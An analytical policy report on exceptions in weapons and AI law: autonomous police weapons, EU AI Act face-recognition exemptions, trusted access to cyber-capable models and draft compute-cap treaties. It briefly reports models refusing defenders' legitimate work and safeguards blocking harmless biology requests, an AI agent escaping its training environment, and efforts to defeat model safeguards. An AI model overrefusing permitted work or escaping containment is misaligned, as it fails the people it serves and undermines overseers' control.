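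Removing that soldier may not take much engineering. The South Korean company DoDAAM has said its sentry gun could originally fire automatically, and that it added a human check because customers asked for one. If so, buyers' caution limited autonomy more than technology did.

The newest cases still mostly involve remote control. In 2025 Florida funded a trial in schools of remotely piloted drones that can fire a pepper irritant at a gunman. In June 2026 a sheriff's department used a drone with a magnet to take a weapon from a suspect (*California Deputies Used Drone With Magnet to Disarm Suspect During Standoff*, 2026). In November, Axon became the only seller of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada, in a $1.2 billion deal (Roebuck, 2026, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*). The deal doesn't involve weapons, but Axon once planned a stun-gun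 drone and will now supply many of the police forces that might buy one.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argues in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* (Guariglia, 2026) that lawmakers have "precious little time" to act. The cases support concern about armed police drones better than predictions about autonomous ones.

### The human rights standard

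In the Geneva Academy's *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the lawyer Maya Brehm uses the term "categorical targeting" to describe how soldiers in war may attack people simply because they belong to the enemy's forces. A machine could in principle apply this rule because it only has to recognise members of a category. But police have to justify force against each individual, so Brehm finds the scope for lawful use of autonomous weapons under human rights law "extremely limited".

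Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with a Harvard law clinic, takes the detailed standard for police use of force from a 1979 UN code of conduct for police and a 1990 set of UN principles. Force must be necessary for a lawful aim and proportionate to it. Police may use lethal force only as a last resort, to protect life or prevent serious injury.

Suppose a man stands outside a shop with a kitchen knife. An officer has to judge whether he is threatening someone, is confused, or has just bought the knife. The officer can talk to him, move people away and wait for help, and must stop using force once the man drops the knife. A machine that recognised only "person with knife" would have almost none of the information needed to judge whether force is lawful. The man might also behave differently in front of a machine, and his fear could look like aggression.

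Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Law Enforcement* (2024) argues that better software would not solve the problem. A weapon with fixed instructions couldn't keep reassessing the situation as the law requires, and one that adapted to subtle changes in behaviour would be too unpredictable for real human control. Amnesty applies this argument to less-lethal weapons too, and warns that police could easily connect such weapons to their face-recognition databases.

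Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, brought the issue of autonomous weapons to the Human Rights Council in 2013. He warned of an "accountability vacuum" if no person controlled the force. His next report, *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, was mainly about bringing national laws on police force up to international standards, but in it he also asked the Council to stay engaged with autonomous weapons. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, said that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement, in war or peace, unless it was established that their use respects the right to life.

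The ICRC, citing the UN human rights office, says that using autonomous weapons against people in policing would "likely be incompatible" with human rights law. The word "likely" is appropriate. Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine could ever read people as well as a person does, but many similar predictions about AI have been wrong. Amnesty's dilemma is also weaker than it looks, since engineers could let a weapon adapt when deciding to hold fire while strictly limiting when it may shoot.

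The argument from responsibility depends less on what machines can do. A court can ask an officer who shoots the man with the knife what he saw and why he fired. If a machine shoots the man, the officer who switched it on may know nothing about that decision, and the programmer never saw him. Legislators could make the police chief liable for every shot, which would help the victim's family get compensation, but there would still be nobody who had judged at the time that the man had to be shot.

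### The case for armed machines

Supporters of police robots have a good argument about safety, since an officer who is not in the room has less reason to panic and can wait. The Sacramento magnet drone, for example, removed a weapon without anyone having to approach the suspect. Police also need tools less deadly than guns. The ICRC lists alternatives to firearms among the requirements for lawful policing, although it warns that these too can kill or encourage excessive force.

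The argument for police use of autonomous weapons is mostly that they keep officers at a distance, which remote-controlled robots already do. Distance also weakens one of the usual justifications for shooting, that the officer's own life was in danger. Police using a robot would need to show that the suspect was endangering someone else.

Autonomy itself would help most in emergencies where a delay of seconds could be fatal. Suppose a gunman is killing children in a school, and a drone already in the corridor loses its radio link. Lethal force would clearly be lawful, and waiting for a pilot could cost lives. But the drone would have to distinguish the gunman from a plain-clothes officer, or from a teacher who had just taken the gun away. Police would also have to install such drones in many schools, most of which would never have a shooting, and accept the risk of mistakes in all of them.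 Such emergencies are a real argument for autonomous force, but a rule written for them would lead police to install many more armed drones than the emergencies require.

Human rights law already binds police in peacetime, and opponents of a new treaty can also argue that this is enough. But courts usually apply that law after someone has died. The European Court of Human Rights ruled on the Moscow theatre siege nine years after it happened. Human rights law also contains much less on which weapons police may buy and store than on when they may use them.

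### From policing to war

The ICRC is mainly worried about weapons spreading from armies to the police. Spread from the police to armies would matter most if states banned the use of autonomous weapons against people in war but still let police buy them. Companies could then keep making and improving the weapons for police, much as police demand keeps tear-gas factories open. An army that decided to break the ban could buy weapons already in production.

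Some products already serve both markets. Smart Shooter, the Israeli company behind the Hebron launcher, also sells aiming systems that soldiers use to shoot down drones. But for now, armies have far more money for autonomous weapons than police do, and no ban to get around, so the police market is not driving the technology.

Borders are a more immediate problem. Mines Action Canada, a campaign group, noted in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* that the CCW's drafters had not imagined such autonomy on the battlefield "or on borders". Using a gun to watch for smugglers and migrants is police work. Digital Rights Alliance's *Protecting Human Rights from Military Technologies* (2023) notes that human rights and refugee law apply to such work. If a neighbouring army attacks, the same gun becomes a weapon of war, possibly within minutes. On 7 October 2023 Hamas used drones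 to knock out remote-controlled guns on the Gaza fence at the start of its attack. A CCW treaty might begin to apply when such an attack starts, but the gun would already be in place.

A similar problem develops more slowly in a rebellion. As with tear gas, a government could try to escape the rules for war by calling the rebels criminals. The stricter police rules on killing should deter an honest government, but a government that ignored both sets of rules would gain from confusion over which set applied.

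### Three possible remedies

The broadest remedy is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, wherever the weapons are used. Amnesty notes that this would rule out almost all autonomous weapons in policing, since police nearly always use weapons against people. Police could still use a system that brought down drones near an airport. Human Rights Watch wants the treaty to apply "under any circumstances", and one of its earlier proposals required human control over the "use of force", a term found in both the law of war and human rights law.

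The ICRC's proposed ban comes close to covering police use because it would apply "in all circumstances", but it is limited to lethal autonomous weapons. That could leave out a stun-gun drone, which is the kind of weapon police are most likely to want. A ban that covered policing would need to include less-lethal weapons by name.

Governments could instead write separate rules for police. The United Nations' *Guidance on less-lethal weapons in law enforcement* (2020) already covers less-lethal weapons one by one, so a section on autonomous ones would fit. Countries that want to keep autonomous weapons for war might accept this approach. But guidance is not binding, and a separate treaty would take years to negotiate and would still treat policing and war separately.

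National law is the quickest option, but existing American laws on armed police drones and robots are patchy. Since 2018 federal law has forbidden anyone to fly a drone with a dangerous weapon without the aviation regulator's permission, but the rule does not cover robots on the ground. Virginia bars its police from using weaponised drones. *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026) is therefore too sweeping when it says that many American lawmakers and residents are realising that no laws protect them from these machines.

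In North Dakota, one word weakened a proposed ban on arming police drones. The original bill would have banned all weapons, but after lobbying by a police association, legislators limited the ban to "lethal" ones. The law they passed in 2015 therefore left police free to arm drones with stun guns or tear gas.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people, in both war and policing, would be the best of the three options because it would apply whether a border guard was acting as a soldier or a police officer. It is also the least likely to survive talks at the CCW, where Russia and the United States each have a veto. The UN General Assembly, which held its own talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025, decides by vote, and its mandate is not limited to armed conflict. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Legal Considerations to UNGA Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) argued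 at those talks that police would come to use the weapons as well. Until such a treaty exists, national bans on all armed police machines that fire without a human decision would do more than waiting for the CCW, at least in countries whose governments are willing to restrain their own police.

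## Police, security and research exceptions in AI law

Some uses of AI are already illegal, with exceptions for the police. The main example is the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. Since 2 February 2025, the banned practices in Article 5 have included live face recognition by police in public places. This ban is binding and courts can enforce it, unlike the draft rules on autonomous weapons. It largely doesn't apply to Denmark and Ireland, which have older opt-outs from EU law on policing.

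### What the ban covers

The Act's term for live face recognition is "real-time remote biometric identification". A system compares the faces of passers-by with a database of known people, without their taking part. The European Parliament wanted to ban this completely, and several governments wanted more freedom for their police, according to Magenta (2026), in *EU warns Italy over facial recognition*. They settled on a ban with three exceptions. Police may use live recognition where strictly necessary to:

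- search for missing people, or for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- prevent a "specific, substantial and imminent" threat to people's lives or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- find or identify someone suspected of a serious crime.

According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, a crime counts as serious only if it is on a list annexed to the Act and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. The list has sixteen entries, including terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking and environmental crime.

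Police can't use these exceptions until their country passes a law allowing it. Governments may allow only some of the three uses, or none, as Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* explains. Police must also assess the effect on people's rights, register the system in an EU database and get permission from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency, they may start before getting permission but must ask for it within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop and delete the data. Police must notify national regulators of each use, and the regulators report to the European Commission every year.

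Suppose someone abducts a child near a railway station. A judge could let police search for the child's face on the station's cameras for two days, but could not let them also search for everyone in the city with an unpaid fine.

This exception is much more precise than the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The AI Act defines "law enforcement", lists the permitted purposes and requires outside approval before most uses. As written, it deals well with the five questions about purpose, quantity, declaration, inspection and disputes.

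According to Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act*, the ban on live face recognition applies only to "deployers", those who use a system, whereas most of the other bans in Article 5 also apply to the companies that supply one. A company may therefore make and sell live face recognition, and a police force may install it before any national law lets officers use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, because it also forbids states to develop or stockpile the banned weapons.

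### Live or after the event

Facial recognition is live if the system captures, compares and identifies faces "without a significant delay", according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The definition includes "limited short delays", so police can't avoid the ban by waiting a minute. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines suggest a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them.

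The ban doesn't cover searches after the event, such as running face recognition on old security-camera footage. Treating live recognition more strictly makes sense because it scans everyone who passes, and officers may stop a person before anyone has properly checked the match. A later search usually starts with a crime and a picture of a suspect. But for someone at a demonstration the difference may be small, because in both cases the police find out who was there.

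The AI Act regulates later searches of footage as a "high-risk" use. Police will generally need permission within 48 hours, except when first identifying a suspect from evidence of a crime, and they may not search without a link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that July postponed the duties for this group of high-risk uses until December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes. Until then, police who search footage later face far fewer conditions under the Act than police who search it live, although data protection law applies to both.

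### Hungary and the banned Pride marches

In March 2025 the Hungarian parliament amended three laws within 24 hours and without public debate. According to a legal analysis published by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, the amendments effectively banned LGBTQ demonstrations, including Budapest Pride. They also made attending one a petty offence and let police use face recognition for all petty offences. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) adds that the authorities can collect the fines as if they were taxes, and that people have no effective way to challenge them.

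If the recognition was live, it was illegal, because none of the three exceptions could cover it. Attending a banned march is not on the list of serious crimes, and the penalty is a fine.

The dispute was therefore about whether police would use facial recognition live or retrospectively. A Commission spokesperson said this would determine whether the ban applied, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, thought the Hungarian law appeared to allow live use and so clearly fell under the ban. Civil-liberties groups called the technology "near real-time" in EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary*.

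The groups have a good argument that the ban applies if police can photograph a marcher and learn the person's name while the march is still going on, because the definition includes short delays to cover such cases. If police ran the photographs a week later, the ban probably would not apply, however trivial the offence. The groups could still rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects privacy and peaceful assembly. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* argues that the amendments breach both the Act and the Charter.

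Budapest Pride went ahead in June 2025 and became Hungary's biggest anti-government demonstration in years, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged*. Police later said they would not pursue the marchers. That autumn the government threatened to prosecute people who attended a Pride event in Pécs. The threat of face recognition did not prevent a large turnout in Budapest, but nobody can count the people who stayed at home because of it.

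### Italy's new law

Italy has used the exceptions more directly. In 2021 its data protection authority declared a planned live face recognition system unlawful. It would have compared passers-by with a watch list of up to 10,000 faces, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time facial recognition system deployment blocked by Italian data protection authority*. In June 2026 Italian police were still using face recognition only after the event, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas* (2026). A decree permitting live use came into force on 30 September, according to Studio Cataldi's *IA*.

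The version ministers approved in August set fairly strict limits on live searches for victims and live use to prevent threats. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* reports that senior officers must apply to a public prosecutor, who can authorise up to fifteen days of use and then fifteen more. The prosecutor must specify the area and the people sought, and police must build a separate database for each purpose. In criminal investigations, a judge authorises the use instead, according to noze's *Italian AI Act decrees*. Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary, so their authorisation probably satisfies the Act, but some members of the governing majority wanted a judge to decide in every case.

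The August text also required police to delete anything they collected without permission, except data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis", but it did not list those legal bases. The data protection authority had already warned that such a vague exception would substantially weaken the safeguards. Police have less reason to seek permission for a search if they can keep the results without it.

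#### Seven days of faces

The most controversial part of the decree is a different provision, which lets the authorities link pictures of people's faces to the identity details on their tickets at certain places and events with special security needs. They keep the data for seven days and may run face recognition if a crime has occurred.

The Italian government argues that collecting the data and recognising the faces are two separate stages. That separation is probably enough to keep the system outside the ban on live recognition. But it also means storing the faces and names of everyone at a football match, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. Magenta reports that the data protection authority thought the definition of the places was too broad. Benifei said the decree risked allowing mass collection of biometric data. In July the Commission reminded Italy that live recognition in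 public was banned, with narrow exceptions.

Italy's interior ministry suspended the face recognition system at Rome's Olimpico stadium in 2025, after the data protection authority challenged its use. The new decree could supply the legal basis the system lacked, according to IrpiMedia, an Italian investigative outlet. In 2014 a company reportedly tested such a system there on 22,000 fans, looking for five people. If the software wrongly matched one innocent fan in a thousand, it would flag about 22 innocent people, more than four for every person sought. The AI Act bars police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on a live match alone. This reduces the danger, but officers could still question the wrong person.

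Interior minister Matteo Piantedosi denied any plan for a "generalised 'Big Brother' system", according to Italy News Online's *Police and AI*. The live rules are mostly consistent with his denial. The seven-day rule is harder to defend because it applies to whole crowds before anyone has committed a crime.

### Defence, national security and research

The AI Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". An introductory paragraph to the Act justifies this partly by the EU treaties, which leave national security to each member state, and partly by the role of international law in military matters (*Recital 24*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

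The AI Act's national security exclusion depends on how someone uses a system. If a security service uses software for national security, that use falls outside the Act, even if a company sold the same software to the police. For example, police can scan a square for an armed robber only if the crime is on the Act's list and a judge gives permission. A security service using the same cameras to look for foreign spies doesn't have to meet either condition under the Act.

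The Act does not define national security. Its definition of law enforcement includes preventing "threats to public security", which can be much the same thing. Human rights groups fear that police will relabel their work as national security to avoid the ban. The guidelines help a little, since they confirm that the Act applies to EU agencies such as Europol and Frontex, the border agency. The EU's Court of Justice held in *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about telephone and internet records, that a government can't escape EU law merely by citing national security. But the ruling may be less useful here, because it concerned duties on telecoms companies, while the AI Act excludes national security work "regardless of the type of entity" that does it.

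The Act has two exclusions for research. The first covers systems developed and used only for science. The second covers research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company may therefore build a face recognition system and try it on volunteers in a laboratory, but the Act can apply once the company tests it on a real street. The second exclusion is easier to check than the research exception for whaling, because outsiders can often see when a company starts selling a product or testing it in public, but it places no limit on what the company builds before then.

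The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Its exclusions are similar but include more conditions. The convention does not cover national defence. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. It also does not cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention has no list of banned uses, so these clauses mostly free governments from general duties, such as assessing risks.

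Leaving armies to international law would be a better answer if states had agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons and other military AI.

### The bans added in 2026

The July 2026 amendment kept the ban on live face recognition and added two bans to Article 5, which have applied since 2 December. They cover AI systems that produce intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

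These bans apply to suppliers as well as users. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits companies from selling a system intended to make such material, or one for which this is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if adequate safeguards are missing. The first rule is based on purpose. The second is closer to a capability-based rule, so a company can't avoid it by saying that it designed its image generator for artists.

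The ban on child abuse material has exceptions that allow police to generate it for an investigation where national law permits, and allow testers to try to make a system produce it to check that the system complies with the ban. The testing exception seems unavoidable, because nobody can be sure a safeguard works without trying to get past it. Someone might falsely claim to be a tester, but the exception covers only legitimate testing.

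### Do the exceptions swallow the rule?

Civil-liberties groups want to remove the exceptions for face recognition, and AlgorithmWatch (2025), a German group, launched a petition with others for a full ban in public spaces in the EU. Their worry is understandable, because police can search a station's cameras for an abducted child within minutes only if somebody has already installed suitable cameras and software. Even a rare exception therefore requires permanent equipment, which a later government could use more widely by changing a law or a setting. People walking past can't tell whether the live search is on. The terrorism exception is also fairly easy to stretch, since it covers a "foreseeable" attack as well as an imminent one, and a government might consider an attack foreseeable for months.

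Governments reply that the technology is useful and that supervised use is safer than unregulated use. Britain, which is outside the EU and has no such ban, is evidence for the second point. Police in England and Wales introduced face recognition in a "legal vacuum", according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026), and the government announced specific laws and an independent watchdog only in November 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says face recognition helps catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year. That figure covers all face recognition, so it doesn't show how much live use adds to searches after the event.

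The British case shows that a rule with exceptions is better than no rule, but not that it is better than a total ban. A total ban would be simpler to enforce because any live search by police would break it, but it would also mean that police sometimes failed to find an abducted child or a terrorist in time.

Courts have ruled against police use of face recognition under older laws. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled against South Wales Police over its use of live face recognition, partly because officers had too much discretion about whom to look for and where. The AI Act's rules on purposes and permission deal with much of that problem. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the privacy and free expression of a man who had travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a protester. Police apparently used face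 recognition first to identify him from pictures online, and later to find and arrest him. The court said live recognition needed the strongest justification, but it did not accept the earlier search merely because police did it after his journey.

The ban has applied for only 22 months, and the evidence so far is mostly about new laws and arguments over them. Italy's decree is about two months old. The annual reports should eventually show how often police use the exceptions, though they won't cover national security work or searches that police fail to report.

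The main disputes in Hungary and Italy have been about police work that may fall just outside the definition of "real-time", rather than about stretching the three permitted purposes. If that pattern continues, strict rules on identifying people in crowds after the event would protect protesters and football fans more than removing one of those purposes would. The postponed rules for high-risk systems would provide some of that protection, and the EU could have let them start on time.

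## Access for defenders and researchers under limits on dangerous AI capabilities

The EU's bans restrict what people do with an AI system, while a limit on a dangerous capability would restrict what the system can do or who may use its most dangerous abilities. Such a limit would face the problem that the Chemical Weapons Convention had with anaesthetics, because people who protect computers or develop vaccines need much the same abilities as attackers.

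Suppose a company that makes hospital software asks an AI model to check its code, and the model finds a mistake that would let an outsider read patients' records. To fix it, the company needs to know where the mistake is and how an intruder would exploit it. A criminal with a copy of the code would ask for the same information in much the same words.

The "types and quantities" test for chemicals is less useful for software flaws. A police force with ten tonnes of a sedative plainly has more than it needs, but a single software flaw may be enough for a serious attack. A better clue is whether the person asking owns the system or has the owner's permission to test it. A model can't easily check that from a conversation, so AI companies have started to vet users instead.

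### Trusted access

The American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI use trusted access, which gives vetted users an AI system with fewer restrictions than the public version. This exception depends mainly on who the user is, though vetted users must also use the system only for permitted purposes.

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anyone could use Fable, but its safeguards passed requests on some topics to a less capable model. Anthropic set these safeguards cautiously, so they sometimes caught harmless requests, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic gave Mythos, which lacked some of the safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through a programme called Project Glasswing. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos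 5 for Select Partners* reports that the programme had roughly 200 partner organisations in more than 15 countries.

The latest pair of models works in the same way. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes. Separate programmes make sense because a vaccine laboratory doesn't need a hacking tool. In June VKTR, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic's planned access for biologists would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep those on cyberattacks.

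OpenAI describes its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, as based on identity and trust, with different levels of access. In April 2026 the company introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted defenders, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who uses them, and contrasted it with Anthropic's approach. The two schemes look more alike now that Anthropic takes applications for access to Mythos.

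OpenAI says that vetted users of its models still may not steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems destructively or without authorisation. These rules resemble the Chemical Weapons Convention's permitted purposes, except that OpenAI, which sells the models, writes the rules and decides who has broken them.

#### How well the restrictions hold

Fable, the public version, uses the same underlying model as Mythos, so anyone who defeats Fable's safeguards gets much of what Anthropic reserves for vetted users. Vetting Mythos customers therefore achieves little unless Fable's safeguards also hold. In its June assessment, Anthropic judged that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

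Anthropic has also changed what the public version allows. It says Fable 5.1 blocks the same risky exchanges as Fable 5 but lets the public look for vulnerabilities in source code. This helps small software companies that would never apply for special access, but it also helps criminals who can get other people's code, and much of the world's code is public.

By default, Anthropic keeps customers' Mythos usage records for 30 days to look for misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* makes an exception for some customers in the cyber programme who already had an arrangement under which Anthropic stores nothing. They may keep that arrangement until Anthropic offers a system that monitors records held by the customer. A bank, for example, has good reasons not to leave details of its weaknesses with a supplier. But for now, if one of these customers misused the model, Anthropic would have less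 evidence to examine.

Trusted access is easier to inspect than the law-enforcement exception for chemicals, because the company can watch most of the use as it happens. But it handles disputes badly, because Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from the customers they vet, and a rejected applicant or a worried outsider has no independent body to turn to. Governments have a limited role. OpenAI gave the American and British governments' AI testing institutes access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate its abilities and safeguards, but somebody would still need to check how the company chooses its customers.

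### What defenders have gained

Defenders complained about the restrictions before they got wider access. Leading models had often refused to help many of them with legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August OpenAI gave vetted defenders another permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Days earlier it had delayed the release of its next model, Astra, which had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

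Anthropic says Project Glasswing has helped secure critically important software. But attackers can still exploit a flaw until someone repairs it, so the number of flaws found is a poor measure of how much safer the software has become.

Repairs can easily fall behind reports of flaws. Volunteers maintain much of the world's shared software, and a volunteer who receives fifty reports in a week can't deal with them all. A list of unrepaired flaws would be very useful to an attacker who stole it.

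Biologists seem to have lost more than other scientists. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a set of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and it attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The average loss is tiny, but a virologist whose whole job falls in the restricted area could lose far more. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, an update in August cut the number of biology requests that Anthropic diverted to a weaker model by roughly 85%. That reduction may mean that the earlier safeguards blocked a lot of harmless work, or that the company decided to accept more risk.

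Public evidence of misuse or leakage is thin. A VKTR headline reads "Anthropic's Most Dangerous AI Reportedly Accessed by Unauthorized Group Days After Launch". Such access, if confirmed, would be a serious failure of access control, but it wouldn't show that anyone used the model in an attack. Companies also have little reason to publicise misuse by customers they have approved. States must declare their permitted work with nerve agents to an outside body, but the public has no comparable account of what vetted users do with these models.

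### Proposals to limit the models themselves

Trusted access assumes that a company may build a dangerous model and then control who uses it, but some people want to stop such a model from being built. Newton's *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (2026) reports that the idea of limiting the intelligence of AI models dominated a conference of AI executives, officials and non-profit leaders in early October 2026.

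#### Two short appeals

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched at the UN in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used to do. It called for clear, verifiable limits with strong enforcement. The text doesn't mention exceptions for safety research, defence or government use. Some limits would need such exceptions more than others. Nobody has a good reason to let an AI system launch nuclear weapons by itself, but a rule against AI that can carry out cyberattacks would also cover the tools that companies use to test their own defences.

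A month later, another statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at nearly everything. The ban would last until most scientists agreed that people could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement. It has no exception for armies or governments, which is a strength, since either could build something as dangerous as a company could. It also doesn't mention safety research, although scientists could hardly reach a consensus without it. The hard part is deciding how close to superintelligence a model may come before studying it counts as developing it.

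#### A draft treaty

Longer texts have to answer that question. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development. The more detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone. That draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China.

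The draft limits the computing power used in training, the process by which a model learns from data. It bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who must be present at the site. The authors would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they use computing power as a rough substitute that inspectors can measure. Anyone may own up to 16 H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, without monitoring. At full speed, those chips would perform 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years.

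Article II of the treaty avoids most arguments about intent by treating any developer that exceeds the limits without authorisation as aiming to create superintelligence. A laboratory that trained a forbidden model could not defend itself by saying it only wanted better weather forecasts.

The main exception, in Article IV, allows the treaty's technical body to authorise "specific carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director considers safe. The carveouts may include supervised training above the 10²⁴ limit. The United States and China could each veto any carveout. The list doesn't name cyber defence, but the director could add it. Defenders could also keep using existing models, because the draft aims to preserve access to current AI.

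The exception for safety evaluations could be risky because somebody has to train a very large model to find out how dangerous it is, so a laboratory might ask to build what the treaty forbids. American officials used similar reasoning when they copied a Soviet germ bomblet to study the threat. But the draft treaty requires outsiders to agree beforehand, whereas Japan issued its own permits to kill whales for research. Two rival governments might still misuse their vetoes, for example by blocking a harmless medical project to gain an advantage in another negotiation.

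Article VIII restricts research as well. The authors estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to approve its training. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or reduce the computing power needed to train it, but permits research on particular applications, such as drug discovery.

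Safety research can also advance capabilities. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began largely as safety research, and it helped turn language models into popular products. Under the draft, officials would have to decide whether a new method of this kind was a safety measure or an advance in capability, and it could easily be both. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it necessary here because limits on computing power would otherwise stop working.

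The draft's ban has no exception for armies. Every state promises not to develop superintelligence "by any means". But the draft does allow less intrusive inspection of sites that matter to national security, with more automatic monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. The authors explain that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, and admit that treating these sites differently could damage the agreement if other states thought it unfair.

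States that follow others' lead worry too little about this concession. It should worry everyone, because a government would be most likely to cheat in a secret military data centre.

 

Smaller countries that join mainly because the United States and China have joined may not object, but they would depend on those two countries to inspect each other. A challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of the governing council, so either country could block an inspection of its own site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it.

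#### OpenAI's proposal

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as a measure.

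In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one did not. Until somebody settles these points, nobody can tell how an exception for research or defence would work. A company might claim that the limit applied only to models it released, but OpenAI's own experience suggests that unreleased models can be dangerous too. In September an AI agent escaped from the closed environment in which the company was training it, and OpenAI says it then stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time.

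Governments would probably want an exception for themselves. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* lists defence against cyber threats among the benefits of AI in its opening, and says that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. A defence ministry could use the same argument to ask for a higher limit than companies have. A model's perplexity would not help decide whether to grant that request, because it measures general ability and can't distinguish a model that is good at repairing software from one that is good at attacking it.

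### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the US Department of Defense disagreed over who may decide which uses are permitted. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. It said it had no interest in either use, but it would not let a supplier set the limits. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

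Anthropic challenged the designations in court. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and as of mid-November the appeals court's ruling still stood.

The government has a reasonable case. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and an army can't rely on a tool that its supplier might switch off during an operation. But "any lawful purpose" is a loose limit when few laws apply. There is no treaty on autonomous weapons, and the American requirement that senior officials review most of them is a Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Anthropic also argued that its models were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous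 weapons, and a manufacturer is well placed to know.

A supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard because the customer can go elsewhere. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The government resisted limits on its own use of AI but, in the same year, imposed limits on other people's use. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5, and the company restored the model for a set of American organisations only after the government approved.

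Neither side is a good judge of its own exception. Congress could pass a law that defines the forbidden uses and gives courts or inspectors access to the records. The law would bind every supplier and answer the objection that a private company is dictating to the armed forces.

### Exceptions that are too wide and bans that are too strict

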